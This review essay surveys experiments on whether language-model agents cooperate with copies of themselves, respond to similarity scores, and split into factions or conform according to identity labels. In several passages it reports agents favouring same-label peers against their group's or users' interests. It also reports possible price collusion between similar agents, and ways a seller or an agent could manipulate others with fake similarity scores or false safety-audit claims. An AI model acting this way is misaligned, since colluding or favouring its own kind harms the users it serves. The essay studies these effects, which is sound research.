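The prompts in Studies 2 and 3 have a different mismatch. The no-name version describes a game "against" other AIs and calls them opponents, while the name version describes a game "with" the named model. The competitive language would probably lower contributions in the no-name condition, making it look as if naming the model increased them. That could have inflated Sonnet 4's increase in Study 3, but it can't have produced the decreases that GPT-4o and Sonnet 4 showed in Study 2.

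Details like these can matter a lot in such games. *More at Stake* (2026) varied the size of the payoffs in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. When no payoff was larger than 1, all five models cooperated more under a selfish persona than under a cooperative one, but at larger payoffs Claude and Gemini did the opposite. If rescaling the payoffs can reverse the effect of an explicit instruction, it would be risky to attribute a half-point change to self-recognition. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) calls for checks on this kind of sensitivity and outlines one that keeps the prisoner's dilemma fixed while varying the persona format, the framing of the instructions and how agents remember past rounds.

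The models' stated reasoning doesn't establish why the effect occurred. Long and Teplica had Gemini 2.5 Flash score each passage of reasoning from 0 (defecting) to 1 (cooperative), after removing the model names. They lost the individual scores and could only compare averages for each round. These averages mostly rose and fell with contributions, and only 5 of 72 correlations were negative. Models that wrote cooperatively therefore tended to give more, but this doesn't explain why a name would make them write or act differently. The models seldom mentioned that they were playing against themselves, and Long and Teplica say they remain uncertain about the cause.

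### Did the models think they were playing themselves?

Long and Teplica did not test a prompt that named a different model. They told GPT-4o that its opponent was either "one other AI agent" or "GPT-4o", so any change in its behaviour could have come from seeing its own name or from seeing any name at all. A named opponent may seem stronger or more familiar than an anonymous one. The experiment could easily have tested this by naming the actual opponent, Sonnet 4, in the prompt. If GPT-4o had reacted in the same way to "Claude Sonnet 4", the effect would not have depended on its being told that it was playing itself.

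The models may not have recognised the name as their own. None of the prompts printed in the appendix tells a model what it is called, and there is evidence that GPT-4o did not know its own name when programmers accessed it directly. It is also doubtful whether Llama 4 and Qwen3 knew theirs. In the authorship test by Bai and colleagues, most models rarely named themselves as the author. This is weak evidence, because guessing an author is harder than knowing one's own name, but it gives no reason to assume that the names worked as intended.

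One of Sonnet 4's remarks also supports this. In that round, it noted that "the human" had mentioned a game with Claude Sonnet 4, and took this to suggest "I'm playing against another AI", which might have different strategic considerations from a human player. Nothing in the remark suggests that it had recognised itself.

The two players in a game also react to each other, so a change in one model's play can spread to the other. In Study 1, the neutral Llama 4's prompts differed only in the name, yet in the name condition it gave 1.85 points less when Qwen3 was collective and 2.49 points more when Qwen3 was selfish. Qwen3 gave 3.35 points less in the first pairing and 3.49 more in the second, so Llama 4 was probably just following it. Llama 4's contributions moved in the same direction as Qwen3's in all nine pairings of Study 1. This may be why Long and Teplica found no clear relation between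 Llama 4's goal and its response to the name.

Over both studies, the two players moved in the same direction in 32 of 36 pairings, so the table above contains fewer independent results than it seems to. The name condition also applied to both players at once, so it is impossible to tell whose prompt started a change. First-round contributions avoid this problem because neither player has anything to react to yet. The 2 to 3 point gaps in the first round of Study 1 show that the prompts directly affected three of the models, though the gaps could come from the name or the other differences in wording.

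The models are also old, with GPT-4o dating from 2024 and the other three from 2025, and GPT-4o may be a poor guide to its successors. When Kundu and colleagues gave nine models a one-round prisoner's dilemma without mentioning similarity, the eight newer ones defected almost every time. GPT-4o chose more or less at random, which makes it easier to shift towards either cooperation or defection.

Even so, the same change of wording in Study 3 made a selfish Qwen3 contribute more and a selfish Llama 4 contribute less, although the true model was the same in both conditions. If the only cause were the switch from "against" to "with", the two models would have to respond to it in opposite ways. A model's name alone can therefore probably raise or lower cooperation. Neither the model's goal nor its behaviour in a group of a different size predicted the direction.

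### Follow-up experiments

No one seems to have published a direct replication. Several studies from 2026 address related questions, mostly with newer models and single-round games, in which the players can't react to each other.

In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) truthfully told each of thirteen models that the other players ran on the same model. A model can understand this statement without knowing its own name. Each agent had to maximise its own reward. A score of 0 corresponds to the worst symmetric Nash equilibrium and 1 to the best joint outcome. In the prisoner's dilemma, where 0 means that both defect, most models scored between 0.2 and 0.65. In a public goods game with four to six agents split into teams and three possible actions, none of the eleven models tested scored above 0.04.

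The positive scores in the prisoner's dilemma suggest that models took into account that they were playing against themselves, since the newer models in Kundu and colleagues' experiment almost always defected without such information. But the two experiments used different models and prompts, and Sinishaw and colleagues did not test their models without telling them this, so some of those models might have cooperated anyway.

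*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) reports games in which models answered open-ended questions, such as to name a city, and earned rewards either for matching another player's answer or for giving a different one. Some prompts described the other player as an identical copy and others as "another person". The description had a sizeable effect on what the models wrote about the other player, but little effect on how often the answers matched. Players in these games have no incentive to defect, however, so the description might still affect models' choices in a prisoner's dilemma.

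The closest follow-up, *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* by Cuhel, Za and Panos, analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven models. Cuhel and colleagues separated two things that a model's name might convey: that the other player is the same model, and that it will reach the same conclusion. Models cooperated as much with a stranger whose decisions were correlated with their own as with a correlated copy. They concluded that apparent self-recognition works through the correlation a model infers, not through identity. They also found large differences between model families, some of which responded in opposite ways.

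This could help to explain why Long and Teplica's results were so unstable. A name alone doesn't specify how closely the other player's choices will match the model's own, so each model has to infer this, and its inference may change with the goal, the size of the group or the phrasing of a sentence. An experimenter can remove this uncertainty by leaving out the name and telling the agents how similar their decisions are.

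## Experiments in which agents are told how similar they are

Kundu and colleagues gave each agent a similarity figure instead of a name. Before a one-round game, the agent read that the other agent's decision-making was, for example, 70% similar to its own. The prompt defined this as how alike the two agents reason and reach conclusions when they face the same strategic problem. It also stated that both agents were still trying to maximise their own points and that the other agent was reading the same information. The agent then gave a probability for each action. In the first experiments, the researchers set the figure at every multiple of ten from 0% to 100%, without measuring any actual similarity.

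An earlier version of the prompt read only "you are X% similar to your opponent". Models interpreted this in at least three ways: as a general similarity in style or values, as the chance that the two answers were correlated, and as the chance that both came from the same distribution. The final wording narrowed the meaning to similarity in decision-making.

Nine models each gave ten answers at each of eleven scores. With so few answers, any single percentage is imprecise, but a pattern across the eleven scores is less likely to be due to chance.

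### How cooperation changed with the score

In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0, six of the nine models defected when told the similarity was 0% and cooperated fully when told it was 100%. These were Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B. Each reached full cooperation between 60% and 80%. DeepSeek, Kimi and Gemma switched abruptly, while Gemini and Grok changed over several steps.

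The other three models behaved differently. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score, even 100%. GPT-4o sometimes cooperated and sometimes defected at every score, and cooperated only slightly more as the score rose. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but its cooperation rate fell back to zero at higher scores.

The similarity score at which the models switched to cooperation changed with the payoffs, as it should if they were weighing one against the other. Multiplying every payoff by 3 or 10 leaves the threshold of the similarity equilibrium at 1/2, and it made no real difference to the models' behaviour. Raising the reward for mutual cooperation from 2 points to 5 or 10, with lone defection always paying one point more, lowers the threshold to 1/5 or 1/10. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma then cooperated almost fully once the score reached a level between 10% and 30%.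 A vague sense of kinship with the other player is unlikely to produce such a close fit to the thresholds.

More reasoning further improved the fit with the theory. Kundu and colleagues ran Gemini at four levels of reasoning effort. At the highest level, it switched sharply from one action to the other at a score of around 50%, as the theory recommends. At a low level, it shifted gradually over a wide range of scores.

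Some models responded differently when the same score was worded differently. When the prompt described the agents by their difference ("30% different" rather than "70% similar"), Gemini and GPT-5.4 mini behaved much the same, but Claude Haiku now defected at every score and Gemma cooperated only at 0% different. Merely mentioning similarity also affected Gemini, Grok and Qwen, which cooperated some of the time after reading only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable.

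### What the models wrote about their choices

Kundu and colleagues had another model check each passage of the models' stated reasoning for 17 kinds of justification. Self-interest was important at every score and in every model. Superrational arguments became more common as the score rose, appearing in up to 96% of passages. Concern for the players' combined welfare was mostly absent. This agrees with how the models responded to the payoffs, so the models that cooperated apparently did so because they expected to earn more.

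GPT-5.4 mini drew the opposite conclusion from its similarity to the other player. At 100%, it reasoned that defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, that the other player would reason the same way, and that both would therefore defect. Like Nagel in Hofstadter's experiment, it held the other player's choice fixed while comparing its own options, so the perfect score only strengthened its prediction that the other player would defect.

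Claude Haiku used both arguments. In one run at 80%, it treated the score as the chance of matching choices and calculated that cooperating was worth 1.6 points and defecting 1.4. In another run at 80%, and again at 100%, its reasoning was the same as GPT-5.4 mini's, that both players would see that defection dominates. Perhaps a perfect score makes Haiku more likely to reason about what two identical players would conclude than about the odds of a match, but there are too few passages to establish this.

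Runs of the same model could lead to different choices even after the same calculation. In two runs at 50%, Kimi found that cooperating and defecting had equal expected value. It cooperated in one run because that made mutual cooperation more likely, and defected in the other because defection has the higher minimum payoff.

### Larger groups and other games

The agents cooperated much less in a public goods game with three players and a multiplier of 1.5. Gemini still contributed at high rates when the similarity score was 60% or higher. DeepSeek and Gemma never contributed more than 42% of the time, and Gemma contributed only when the score was 100%. Claude Haiku never contributed.

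The similarity equilibrium doesn't predict this drop. With three players, contributing raises a player's expected points if (1.5 / 3) × (1 + 2b) is more than 1, so b must be above 1/2, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Kundu and colleagues suggest that the models contributed less because, at a similarity of 50% to each of the other two players, both will follow only 25% of the time. But a player maximising its expected points doesn't need both to follow, because each follower adds half a point to its total whatever the third player does. At 80%, a contributed point returns 1.3 points on average, so an agent that used the score as its value of b and didn't contribute lowered its expected points. The models may have been cautious or found the calculation harder with more players.

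In the traveler's dilemma, where cooperating means both sellers name the top price, Gemini and DeepSeek mostly acted as they had in the prisoner's dilemma, although DeepSeek undercut the other seller at a similarity score of 100%. Gemma named the top price only at 100%, and then about 60% of the time. Telling some models that they are similar can therefore make them keep prices high, at customers' expense, as readily as it makes them share points.

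In the remaining two games, low similarity scores changed how models played. In the *stag hunt*, two players get 5 points each if both hunt a stag, while hunting a hare gives a safe 3 and hunting a stag alone gives nothing. Models usually chose the stag when nobody mentioned similarity, but did so less often when given a low score. In *chicken*, two drivers head towards each other, and each prefers to go straight while the other gives way. With no score, most models gave way about 90% of the time. At a score of 0%, Gemma always went straight. Its reasoning was that a completely different player would do the opposite and give way. Some models therefore took "0% similar" to mean that the two decisions are opposed, although it could also mean that they are unrelated.

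### Scores from dice and coin tosses

A real similarity score would have to come from some test, so Kundu and colleagues next told five of the models which test had supposedly produced the score. Seven of the ten tests were published, including expert exam questions, moral dilemmas, a personality questionnaire and a survey of career interests. The researchers devised the other three. One measured how agents play the prisoner's dilemma at different similarity scores, and should have been highly relevant. The other two were irrelevant, because an external process rolled a die or tossed a coin many times for each agent and the score was the share of results that matched. The researchers told each agent in the prompt that anything it wrote was disregarded, and urged it to think hard about how much the test mattered.

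The source of the similarity score made little difference. Gemini and Claude Haiku cooperated on the basis of matching coin tosses, while GPT-5.4 mini defected regardless of the score. Only DeepSeek and Gemma recognised that the two random tests were uninformative, and even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the random score reached 100%. Kundu and colleagues compare the effect of these random scores with an experiment in which people were more helpful to strangers who seemed to share their birthday.

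Naming a test in the prompt also changed Haiku's behaviour. Its cooperation rose steadily with the similarity score and stayed high at scores of about 60% and above. The earlier collapse in its cooperation at high scores was therefore specific to one prompt, and is weak evidence of how it generally treats similar agents.

These results weaken the case that models use the score as evidence. Several models adjust their behaviour precisely to the size of the score but show little sign of checking whether it is meaningful. A seller that could insert an invented score into a buyer's prompt might therefore get better terms from the buyer's agent.

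### Scores that somebody actually measured

Kundu and colleagues then computed scores for pairs drawn from the same five models, using 150 questions from each of four tests. The first method counted how often the two models gave the same answer. In the second, each model read the other's answers, reasoning, or both, and then estimated how similar the two models were. The estimating model didn't see its own answers or know that it would later play a game using the estimate. During the game, each agent saw only the score.

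Most scores fell between 62% and 99%. The exception was the rate of matching answers on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, where models often disagreed. When they read each other's answers and reasoning on that exam, the models still judged themselves highly similar to one another. The estimates depended more on which model was judging than on which was being judged.

The average payoffs below are for the prisoner's dilemma, where mutual defection gives 1 and mutual cooperation gives 2.

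| Test | Matching answers | Estimate from answers and reasoning | Estimate from answers only | Estimate from reasoning only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb-like problems | 1.43 | 1.55 | 1.71 | 1.62 |
| Personality | 1.71 | 1.63 | 1.40 | 1.80 |
| Moral choices | 1.73 | 1.73 | 1.67 | 1.70 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 1.02 | 1.62 | 1.41 | 1.57 |

The method matters a great deal on the exam, where the same models answering the same questions almost always defected under one similarity score and cooperated more often than not under another. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, a post about this line of research, Tewolde concludes that agents tend to overestimate their similarity to other models. That is probably right, but matching answers are an imperfect standard. Two agents answering at random would agree on about 49% of the moral choices and none of the exam questions, so a raw agreement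 rate depends partly on how many answers a question allows. Two models could also reason similarly about a hard problem and still get different results.

Average payoffs also don't show which models benefit. Suppose that four models always cooperate at the similarity scores they receive, one always defects, and each is equally likely to meet any of the five, including itself. The cooperators earn 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 on average and the defector earns 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.6. The overall average is a fairly high 1.8, but the model that ignores similarity earns the most. GPT-5.4 mini ignores similarity in this way, and its answers about personality or morality may not reveal it, though a score based on play in the game itself would be more likely to.

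### Comparison with other ways to obtain cooperation

Similarity scores are one of several mechanisms that might lead selfish agents to cooperate. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four other mechanisms in the prisoner's dilemma, the traveler's dilemma, a three-player public goods game and a trust game. The comparison covered six model configurations and more than 50,000 decisions.

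Under *repetition*, the same players met again with 80% probability after each round and could see the last three rounds. Under *reputation*, partners changed every round, but each player could see its new partner's record. One version also showed the records of that partner's earlier partners. *Mediation* let a player hand its decision to a third party with a published plan, such as cooperating only if everyone else had also delegated. *Contracts* attached payments between players to particular actions. The agents proposed and voted on the terms for both mediation and contracts.

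Tewolde and colleagues proved that all four devices can sustain cooperation among rational, selfish players, though repetition and the fuller form of reputation require a high enough chance of another round. Mutual defection is also still an equilibrium, so the theory can't predict whether models will cooperate. In the table, 0 means that everyone defects and 1 means that everyone cooperates. The figures for similarity come from Kundu and colleagues.

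| Device | Average result |
|---|---|
| None | 0.07 |
| Reputation, including partners' partners | 0.23 |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.32 |
| Repetition | 0.59 |
| Mediation | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.80 |
| Similarity, matching answers | 0.02 to 0.73 |
| Similarity, models' own estimates | 0.40 to 0.80 |

At its best, a similarity score works as well as contracts, even though it is only a single sentence in a prompt. But the comparison favours similarity, because its figures come from the prisoner's dilemma alone, while the others are averages over four games. Tewolde and colleagues found that models did best in the prisoner's dilemma. Few models contributed in the three-player game, so similarity would probably rank lower if it were tested in all four games. The studies also used different models. Tewolde cautions that the ranking of the other devices is provisional too, because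 *CoopEval* tested only one or two versions of each.

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde and colleagues also simulated a population in which models that earned more became more common. Repetition, mediation and contracts then all scored 0.99 or higher, because agents that handled them badly became less common. This points to a more basic weakness of similarity scores. They do not penalise a defector whose score stays high, so the defector in the example with five models would spread.

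### Shared reasoning or a shared model

The similarity prompt doesn't mention which model the other player runs on, so an agent can respond to the score without any notion of a copy. Cuhel and colleagues, who found that correlation matters and shared identity does not, told their agents only whether the other player would reach the same conclusion. The score experiments extend this to degrees of similarity. Together, the two studies suggest that when a model cooperates more with its copy, it is more likely to do so because of what it expects the copy to do than out of loyalty to its own kind, at least in games with clear payoffs.

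But the expectation doesn't lead every model to the same action. Cuhel and colleagues found that the same instruction to be rational moved some model families in opposite directions. Their method needs only 5 to 10 trial scenarios to predict a model's choices in new ones, and on average it explained about half of the variation in those choices. A company could therefore get a rough idea of how its agent will treat similar agents before deploying it, but it would have to test that particular model.

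An agent may also work out the similarity for itself. *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation* (Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents that planned their actions in social dilemmas consistently settled on stable cooperation. Kundu and colleagues explain that these agents could infer similarity from a full record of earlier play, either with each other or separately against the same scripted opponents. Meulemans and colleagues model such an agent as uncertain about its own decision procedure. As it deliberates, it learns about itself, and also about the other player if that player has behaved like it in the past. Its decision to cooperate then predicts that a similar partner will cooperate too. Meulemans and colleagues call the stable outcome of such reasoning an *embedded equilibrium*.

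This is closer to ordinary deployment, in which agents may have records of past dealings but no similarity score. It is also harder to interpret, because a record shows how a partner has behaved as well as how similar it is. An agent might cooperate to reward past cooperation, or because it expects the partner to respond to its future conduct. Kundu and colleagues ruled out most of these alternatives by showing agents only a similarity score.

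More capable models may be more open to this kind of reasoning. Kundu and colleagues quote Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.7, which reports that more capable models had more favourable attitudes to evidential decision theory. Oesterheld and others found the same trend in 2025 using multiple-choice questions about Newcomb-like problems. Some questions test understanding, and others ask for an opinion, such as whether exact copies should cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. If the trend carries over to behaviour, future agents will be more willing to cooperate with their copies, including on prices. But a model's opinion about a hypothetical case may not match its choice in a game with points at stake. The score experiments can't show whether the trend carries over, because they mostly used smaller or cheaper models.

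### Alike without being told

Two copies can also make the same choice without considering each other. Ballestero and colleagues call this *primary* monoculture and distinguish it from *strategic* monoculture, in which agents become more or less alike because it benefits them. To separate the two, they added a version of their city-naming games with no reward for matching or differing, and had both people and 16 models play.

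When any valid answer would do, each of the 16 models matched another run of itself substantially more often than people matched each other, which is called primary monoculture. The match rate also rose when matching was rewarded and fell when differing was rewarded, which shows strategic monoculture. Runs of the same model matched 72% of the time when rewarded for matching, compared with 31% for people. When rewarded for differing, they still matched 27% of the time, compared with 4% for people.

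In the second case, the models often reasoned correctly that they should pick something obscure, but two copies would pick the same obscure thing. Copies can avoid this only by choosing at random, which language models do poorly. Asking them to list many valid answers and then draw one at random helped, as did a setting that makes a model's output more variable. Pairs of different models matched less often than copies did, whether or not matching was rewarded.

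Agents can get worse results when they fail to act differently from each other. Ballestero and colleagues give the example of two firms whose AI agents screen the same job applicants, each reading either CVs or reference letters. If both agents read the same type of document, they make the same mistakes, and 69% of the people hired are highly productive, compared with 73% if one reads CVs and the other reads letters. This difference occurs whether or not either agent knows that the other is a copy.

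Most of the models tested by Kundu and colleagues cooperated more as the stated similarity rose. This graded response is the clearest sign so far that models can take a copy's likely decision into account, and it is more informative than a single reaction to a name. But when similarity wasn't mentioned, the newer models almost always defected, and a buying agent in real use will rarely be given a similarity percentage. At most it will see a label such as "qwen-sales-2", and it will have to decide whether the label is true and what it implies.

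## Experiments with true, false and hidden identity labels in groups of agents

Suppose a bakery's buying agent runs on Qwen and keeps ordering from a mill whose selling agent, named "qwen-sales-2", also runs on Qwen. The buying agent could be responding to the name, or to a similarity in how the two agents write or reason. A researcher can find out which by swapping the selling agent's name with that of another mill's agent, which runs on a different model, and changing nothing else. If the orders follow the name, the label is the cause. If they stay with the mill whose agent runs on Qwen, the cause must be how that agent writes or reasons. A further test without names gives a baseline, because any preference that remains can't come from a label.

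### Two voting games with shuffled labels

Del Giudice and colleagues used this method on groups of 9, 12 and 25 agents. The agents ran on up to five open-weight models, which anyone can download, each from a different family: Gemma, GPT-OSS, Nemotron, Qwen and GLM.

In every round, each agent cast a vote and sent it, with a short message, to two other agents of its choice. In *Leader Election*, the group won if at least three quarters of the votes went to one agent within 20 rounds. In *Exclusion*, the agents voted to remove members one at a time, and each removal took about two thirds of the votes. The group won if it shrank to the starting size of the smallest family or below within 20 rounds, or 30 for the largest groups. The whole group won or lost together, and the instructions gave no agent a reason to prefer its own family.

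The three conditions differed only in their labels. With hidden labels, agents saw each other under names such as "agent_0". With true labels, they saw "agent_0 (Qwen)", and each agent's prompt also named its own family. With false labels, the researchers shuffled the family names so that every agent had a wrong one, both in its own prompt and in everyone else's. They tested each combination of game, group size and labels with families of equal and unequal size, for a total of 36 experiments of 50 runs each.

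### How to measure a split

Del Giudice and colleagues used two measures. One is the ratio of same-label to cross-label agreement, which they calculated in three steps:

1. For agents A and B, take the rounds in which A wrote to B, and find how often B's next vote matched the vote A had sent. If A wrote to B four times and B's next vote matched three times, the score from A to B is 0.75. If A never wrote to B, the score is 0.
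2. Average these scores over all pairs with the same label, and separately over all pairs with different labels.
3. Divide the same-label average by the cross-label average.

A ratio of 1 means that labels make no difference. If the averages are 0.30 and 0.15, the ratio is 2. The ratio rises if agents follow others with their label more often. It also rises if agents write to those others more often, because pairs without contact score 0.

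The researchers used the other measure to check whether the group had split into camps, which a high ratio alone doesn't establish. For each pair of agents, they counted the matching votes in both directions. A standard algorithm then used these counts, but not the labels, to sort the agents into communities with many matches inside them and few between them. Adjusted mutual information measures how closely these communities correspond to the labels. It is about 0 if they overlap no more than expected by chance, and 1 if they are identical.

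The researchers counted an experiment as a split only if each of the two measures passed two significance tests. When the labels were false, they compared the same communities first with the visible labels and then with the true models.

### The groups split along the visible labels

All 24 experiments with true or false labels met this standard, and none of the 12 with hidden labels did. The table shows how closely communities matched labels when families were the same size.

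| Labels shown | Communities compared with | Leader Election: 9, 12, 25 agents | Exclusion: 9, 12, 25 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden | True models | 0.08, 0.06, 0.03 | 0.04, 0.05, 0.04 |
| True names | True models | 0.53, 0.31, 0.28 | 0.76, 0.62, 0.61 |
| False names | Visible labels | 0.35, 0.23, 0.24 | 0.69, 0.58, 0.59 |
| False names | True models | 0.10, 0.04, 0.07 | 0.13, 0.03, 0.05 |
| Shuffled colours | Visible labels | 0.28, 0.21, 0.21 | 0.95, 0.75, 0.84 |

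When the labels were false, the communities matched the labels and hardly matched the true models. The two exceptions were both in groups of nine with families of four, three and two. In such a group, giving everyone a wrong name always means giving all the members of one family the same wrong name, so the true models and the labels overlap.

The last row comes from a version that replaced model family names with colours such as teal and coral, with each colour covering at least two families. Colours split the Exclusion groups more sharply than model names did, and the Leader Election groups slightly less sharply. The reputation of a name like GPT or Qwen therefore can't be causing the split.

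The agents' messages also reflected the labels. No message named a model family when the labels were hidden, but in the groups of twelve that the researchers checked, about a third to three fifths did when the labels were visible. In one election, a Qwen model with a false GPT label said it was moving its support to a candidate labelled GPT, explaining, "As a fellow Gpt agent, supporting a Qwen representative weakens our collective influence."

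Models rarely detected that their own label was false. Del Giudice and colleagues asked each model for its family, using the game's instructions. Without a label, the models named the correct family in 35% of answers. With a false label, they repeated the label in 78% of answers and named their true family in 11%.

The agents' true models left traces in the style of their messages. Each agent's model assigned a slightly higher probability to messages from its own family, whatever the labels. The researchers also measured the probability that the model assigned to voting as a given peer had voted. With hidden labels, this probability was only very slightly higher for peers from the same family. With false labels, the difference was larger and favoured peers with the same label. The traces of the true models therefore had little influence on the agents' votes.

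The Gemma family contributed more than its share to this effect. Without it, labels still split every group the researchers tested, but less strongly. In Exclusion with nine agents and true names, the match fell from 0.76 to 0.53.

### What the labels cost

Over the two games, groups with true labels took on average 30% more rounds than groups with hidden labels and generated 55% more tokens, the word fragments that models write in. The success rate was 96% with hidden labels, 81% with true labels and 86% with false labels. In each cell of the table, the first figure is for hidden labels and the second is for true labels. The science quiz is a third task, described below.

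| Task | Agents | Success | Rounds | Tokens (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader Election | 9 | 100% → 96% | 6.9 → 9.8 | 91 → 161 |
| Leader Election | 12 | 99% → 86% | 7.2 → 10.5 | 114 → 208 |
| Leader Election | 25 | 99% → 84% | 7.9 → 10.9 | 216 → 403 |
| Exclusion | 9 | 100% → 89% | 12.0 → 13.9 | 166 → 227 |
| Exclusion | 12 | 83% → 50% | 17.3 → 18.8 | 219 → 295 |
| Exclusion | 25 | 8% → 0% | 29.9 → 30.0 | 623 → 711 |
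| Science quiz | 9 | 82% → 75% | 8.4 → 11.0 | 316 → 346 |
| Science quiz | 12 | 72% → 64% | 12.6 → 14.5 | 395 → 430 |

The success rates of 96% and 81% exclude the Exclusion experiment with 25 agents, which almost no group finished. Including it would lower the rates to 81% and 67%, a drop of about the same size. Much of the drop comes from Exclusion with 12 agents, where the success rate fell by about 33 percentage points.

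In the quiz, agents discussed 198 graduate-level science questions and elected a leader, whose answer became the group's. Labels split these groups too, even though each question had a correct answer. A group failed if its leader was wrong or it didn't elect one in time, so the lower scores may partly reflect slow elections rather than worse reasoning.

One case suggests that labels can affect answers as well as votes. A Qwen agent had the right answer but voted for another Qwen agent that had a wrong one, on the grounds that "Qwen models are usually reliable". In the next round, two Qwen agents sent it arguments for the wrong answer, and it switched to that answer. The group then elected the agent it had voted for earlier and got the question wrong.

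### Why a colour is enough

Agents can split into groups without believing that they share a model. An agent labelled teal sided with other teal agents, although no model family is called Teal. An agent with a false GPT label may still favour other "GPT" agents because it takes them for copies, or at least relatives, of itself. The experiment with names can't rule this out, since models mostly accepted the false label as their own.

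It is less clear that the agents favoured their own group for its own sake. They had to agree on a name, and the candidates differed in little except their numbers and labels. The agents could easily have used a shared label to guess whom others would support. If they did, they were acting on an expectation that their decisions would match, as in the experiments of Cuhel and colleagues.

The rules of Exclusion may also have encouraged agents to split by family. With families of equal size, the game ended when the number of agents left equalled the size of one family, so removing all the other families was an obvious plan. This could explain why the labels mattered more in Exclusion than in Leader Election.

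An agent also lost nothing by siding with its group, except a share in the whole group's success. This matters because *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) attributes much of the favouritism between arbitrary groups to tasks in which the agent loses nothing by it, and finds that the favouritism depends on what agents have seen their group do. In the bakery example, by contrast, a buying agent that favoured a mill with higher prices would cost its user money.

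Del Giudice and colleagues also tested only fairly small models, and no closed ones such as Claude or the GPT models behind ChatGPT. Their results are strong evidence that visible labels can divide a group of agents, but they don't show how often this happens among the most capable models.

### Following a wrong majority

Labels can also affect which answers an agent accepts. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, adapted a 1950s experiment in which Solomon Asch asked people to compare the lengths of lines. When everyone else in the room gave the same wrong answer, Asch's participants went along with it about 32% of the time.

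Soffer and colleagues tested 12 open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families on nine tasks, including line comparison, science questions and logic puzzles. A model first answered each question alone. If it was right, the researchers asked it the question again in a fresh context and included the answers of seven other participants, who all chose the same wrong option. The conformity rate is the share of these questions on which the model switched to that option.

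The researchers scripted the seven answers, each a single letter, so there was no writing style to recognise and no other model whose reasoning might be similar. Any difference between the effects of an "own-group" and an "other-group" majority must therefore come from the label. They tested three kinds of group: blue and green teams, AI assistants and humans, and model families.

| Groups | No labels | Majority from own group | Majority from other group |
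|---|---|---|---|
| Blue and green | 13.3% | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| AI and human | 13.3% | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| Model families | 13.3% | 16.4% | 6.9% |
| Average | 13.3% | 16.7% | 7.6% |

Compared with unlabelled participants, models on average followed their own group more and the other group less, and the other group's label had the larger effect. As Del Giudice and colleagues also found, an arbitrary colour label was enough to produce these effects. Models discounted the other colour more than they discounted another model family.

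The increase for a majority from the model's own family, from 13.3% to 16.4%, was not statistically significant. Soffer and colleagues attribute this to one small model, Llama 3.2 3B, which conformed 40.8% of the time without labels and less with any label. Without that model, the increase is 4.4 points and significant, but excluding an outlier after seeing the results makes this weak evidence.

A direct comparison between the model's own family (16.4%) and the other family (6.9%) doesn't need the exclusion, and the 9.5-point gap is highly significant. This comparison is also closer to the definition of identity discrimination, because only the peers' labels change. The version without labels also has a prompt that doesn't mention groups.

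However, the other family was always GPT, so the gap might partly reflect distrust of that name. Testing this would require another family as the out-group. The result with colours suggests that such distrust is at most part of the explanation.

### A correct ally can make things worse

Asch found that conformity fell from about 32% to 5.5% when one other person gave the correct answer. Soffer and colleagues gave their models such an ally by having one of the seven participants answer correctly. Without labels, the average conformity rate was almost the same with an ally (14.1%) as without one (13.3%).

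When agents had group labels, the effect of an ally that gave the correct answer depended on the ally's group. When the wrong majority came from the model's own group, an ally from the other group raised the model's conformity from 16.7% to 21.4%, while an ally from its own group barely changed it (16.4%). When the wrong majority came from the other group, an ally from the model's own group lowered conformity from 7.6% to 5.2%.

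This may be because the model distinguishes more sharply between the two groups when the answers come from both than when all seven have the same label. In a team with several Qwen agents and one GPT agent, a correction from the GPT agent might then strengthen the mistake it was meant to fix.

The researchers also labelled participants by whether they were supposedly trained or audited for safety. These labels had a larger effect than group membership. When the prompt didn't mention the model's own status, conformity to the majority was 19.6% if the majority had the safety label and 6.2% if it didn't. An agent could gain influence over such models simply by claiming to have passed an audit.

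### Whether reasoning removes the effect

In all these tests, models had to answer with a single letter. Soffer and colleagues then repeated them with an instruction to reason before answering. Without labels, conformity fell by half to 6.7%. It was 8.1% when the majority came from the model's own group and 5.6% when it came from the other group, but neither differed significantly from the rate without labels.

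Soffer and colleagues conclude that reasoning neutralises most of the group effects. In the direct comparison, however, the gap between own-group and other-group majorities fell from 9.1 to 2.4 points but was still significant. Between model families the gap was 3.3 points, so models were still more likely to make a mistake if their own family was making it.

Reasoning didn't prevent the splits that Del Giudice and colleagues found, either. Their agents often reasoned at length before voting, and sometimes used the labels as premises. Reasoning may help most when a model can check its own answer, which it can't do in the same way when voting for a leader or choosing between two equally good mills.

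### Debates between copies

Copies can also influence each other when the labels show only who wrote each answer. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, studied debates in which five copies of a model answered a question, read one another's answers and answered again. In the main version, each agent saw its own previous answer, labelled as its own, and one other agent's answer. In the anonymised version, it saw the same two answers unlabelled and in random order.

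Choi and colleagues compared how often an agent adopted the other agent's answer with how often it kept its own when the two answers differed. On a set of medical questions, Qwen 2.5 32B adopted the other agent's answer 80% of the time and kept its own 19% of the time. In the anonymised debate, the figures were 51% and 49%.

The even split is expected, because both answers come from copies of one model and, without marks, a copy can't tell which is its own. The marks moved agents away from that split, towards the other's answer, in 18 of 20 combinations of five models and four sets of questions. Some of these shifts were small, and a few anonymised debates were uneven by as much as 0.16 (on a scale where 1 would mean always adopting the other's answer), so chance could account for the smaller shifts.

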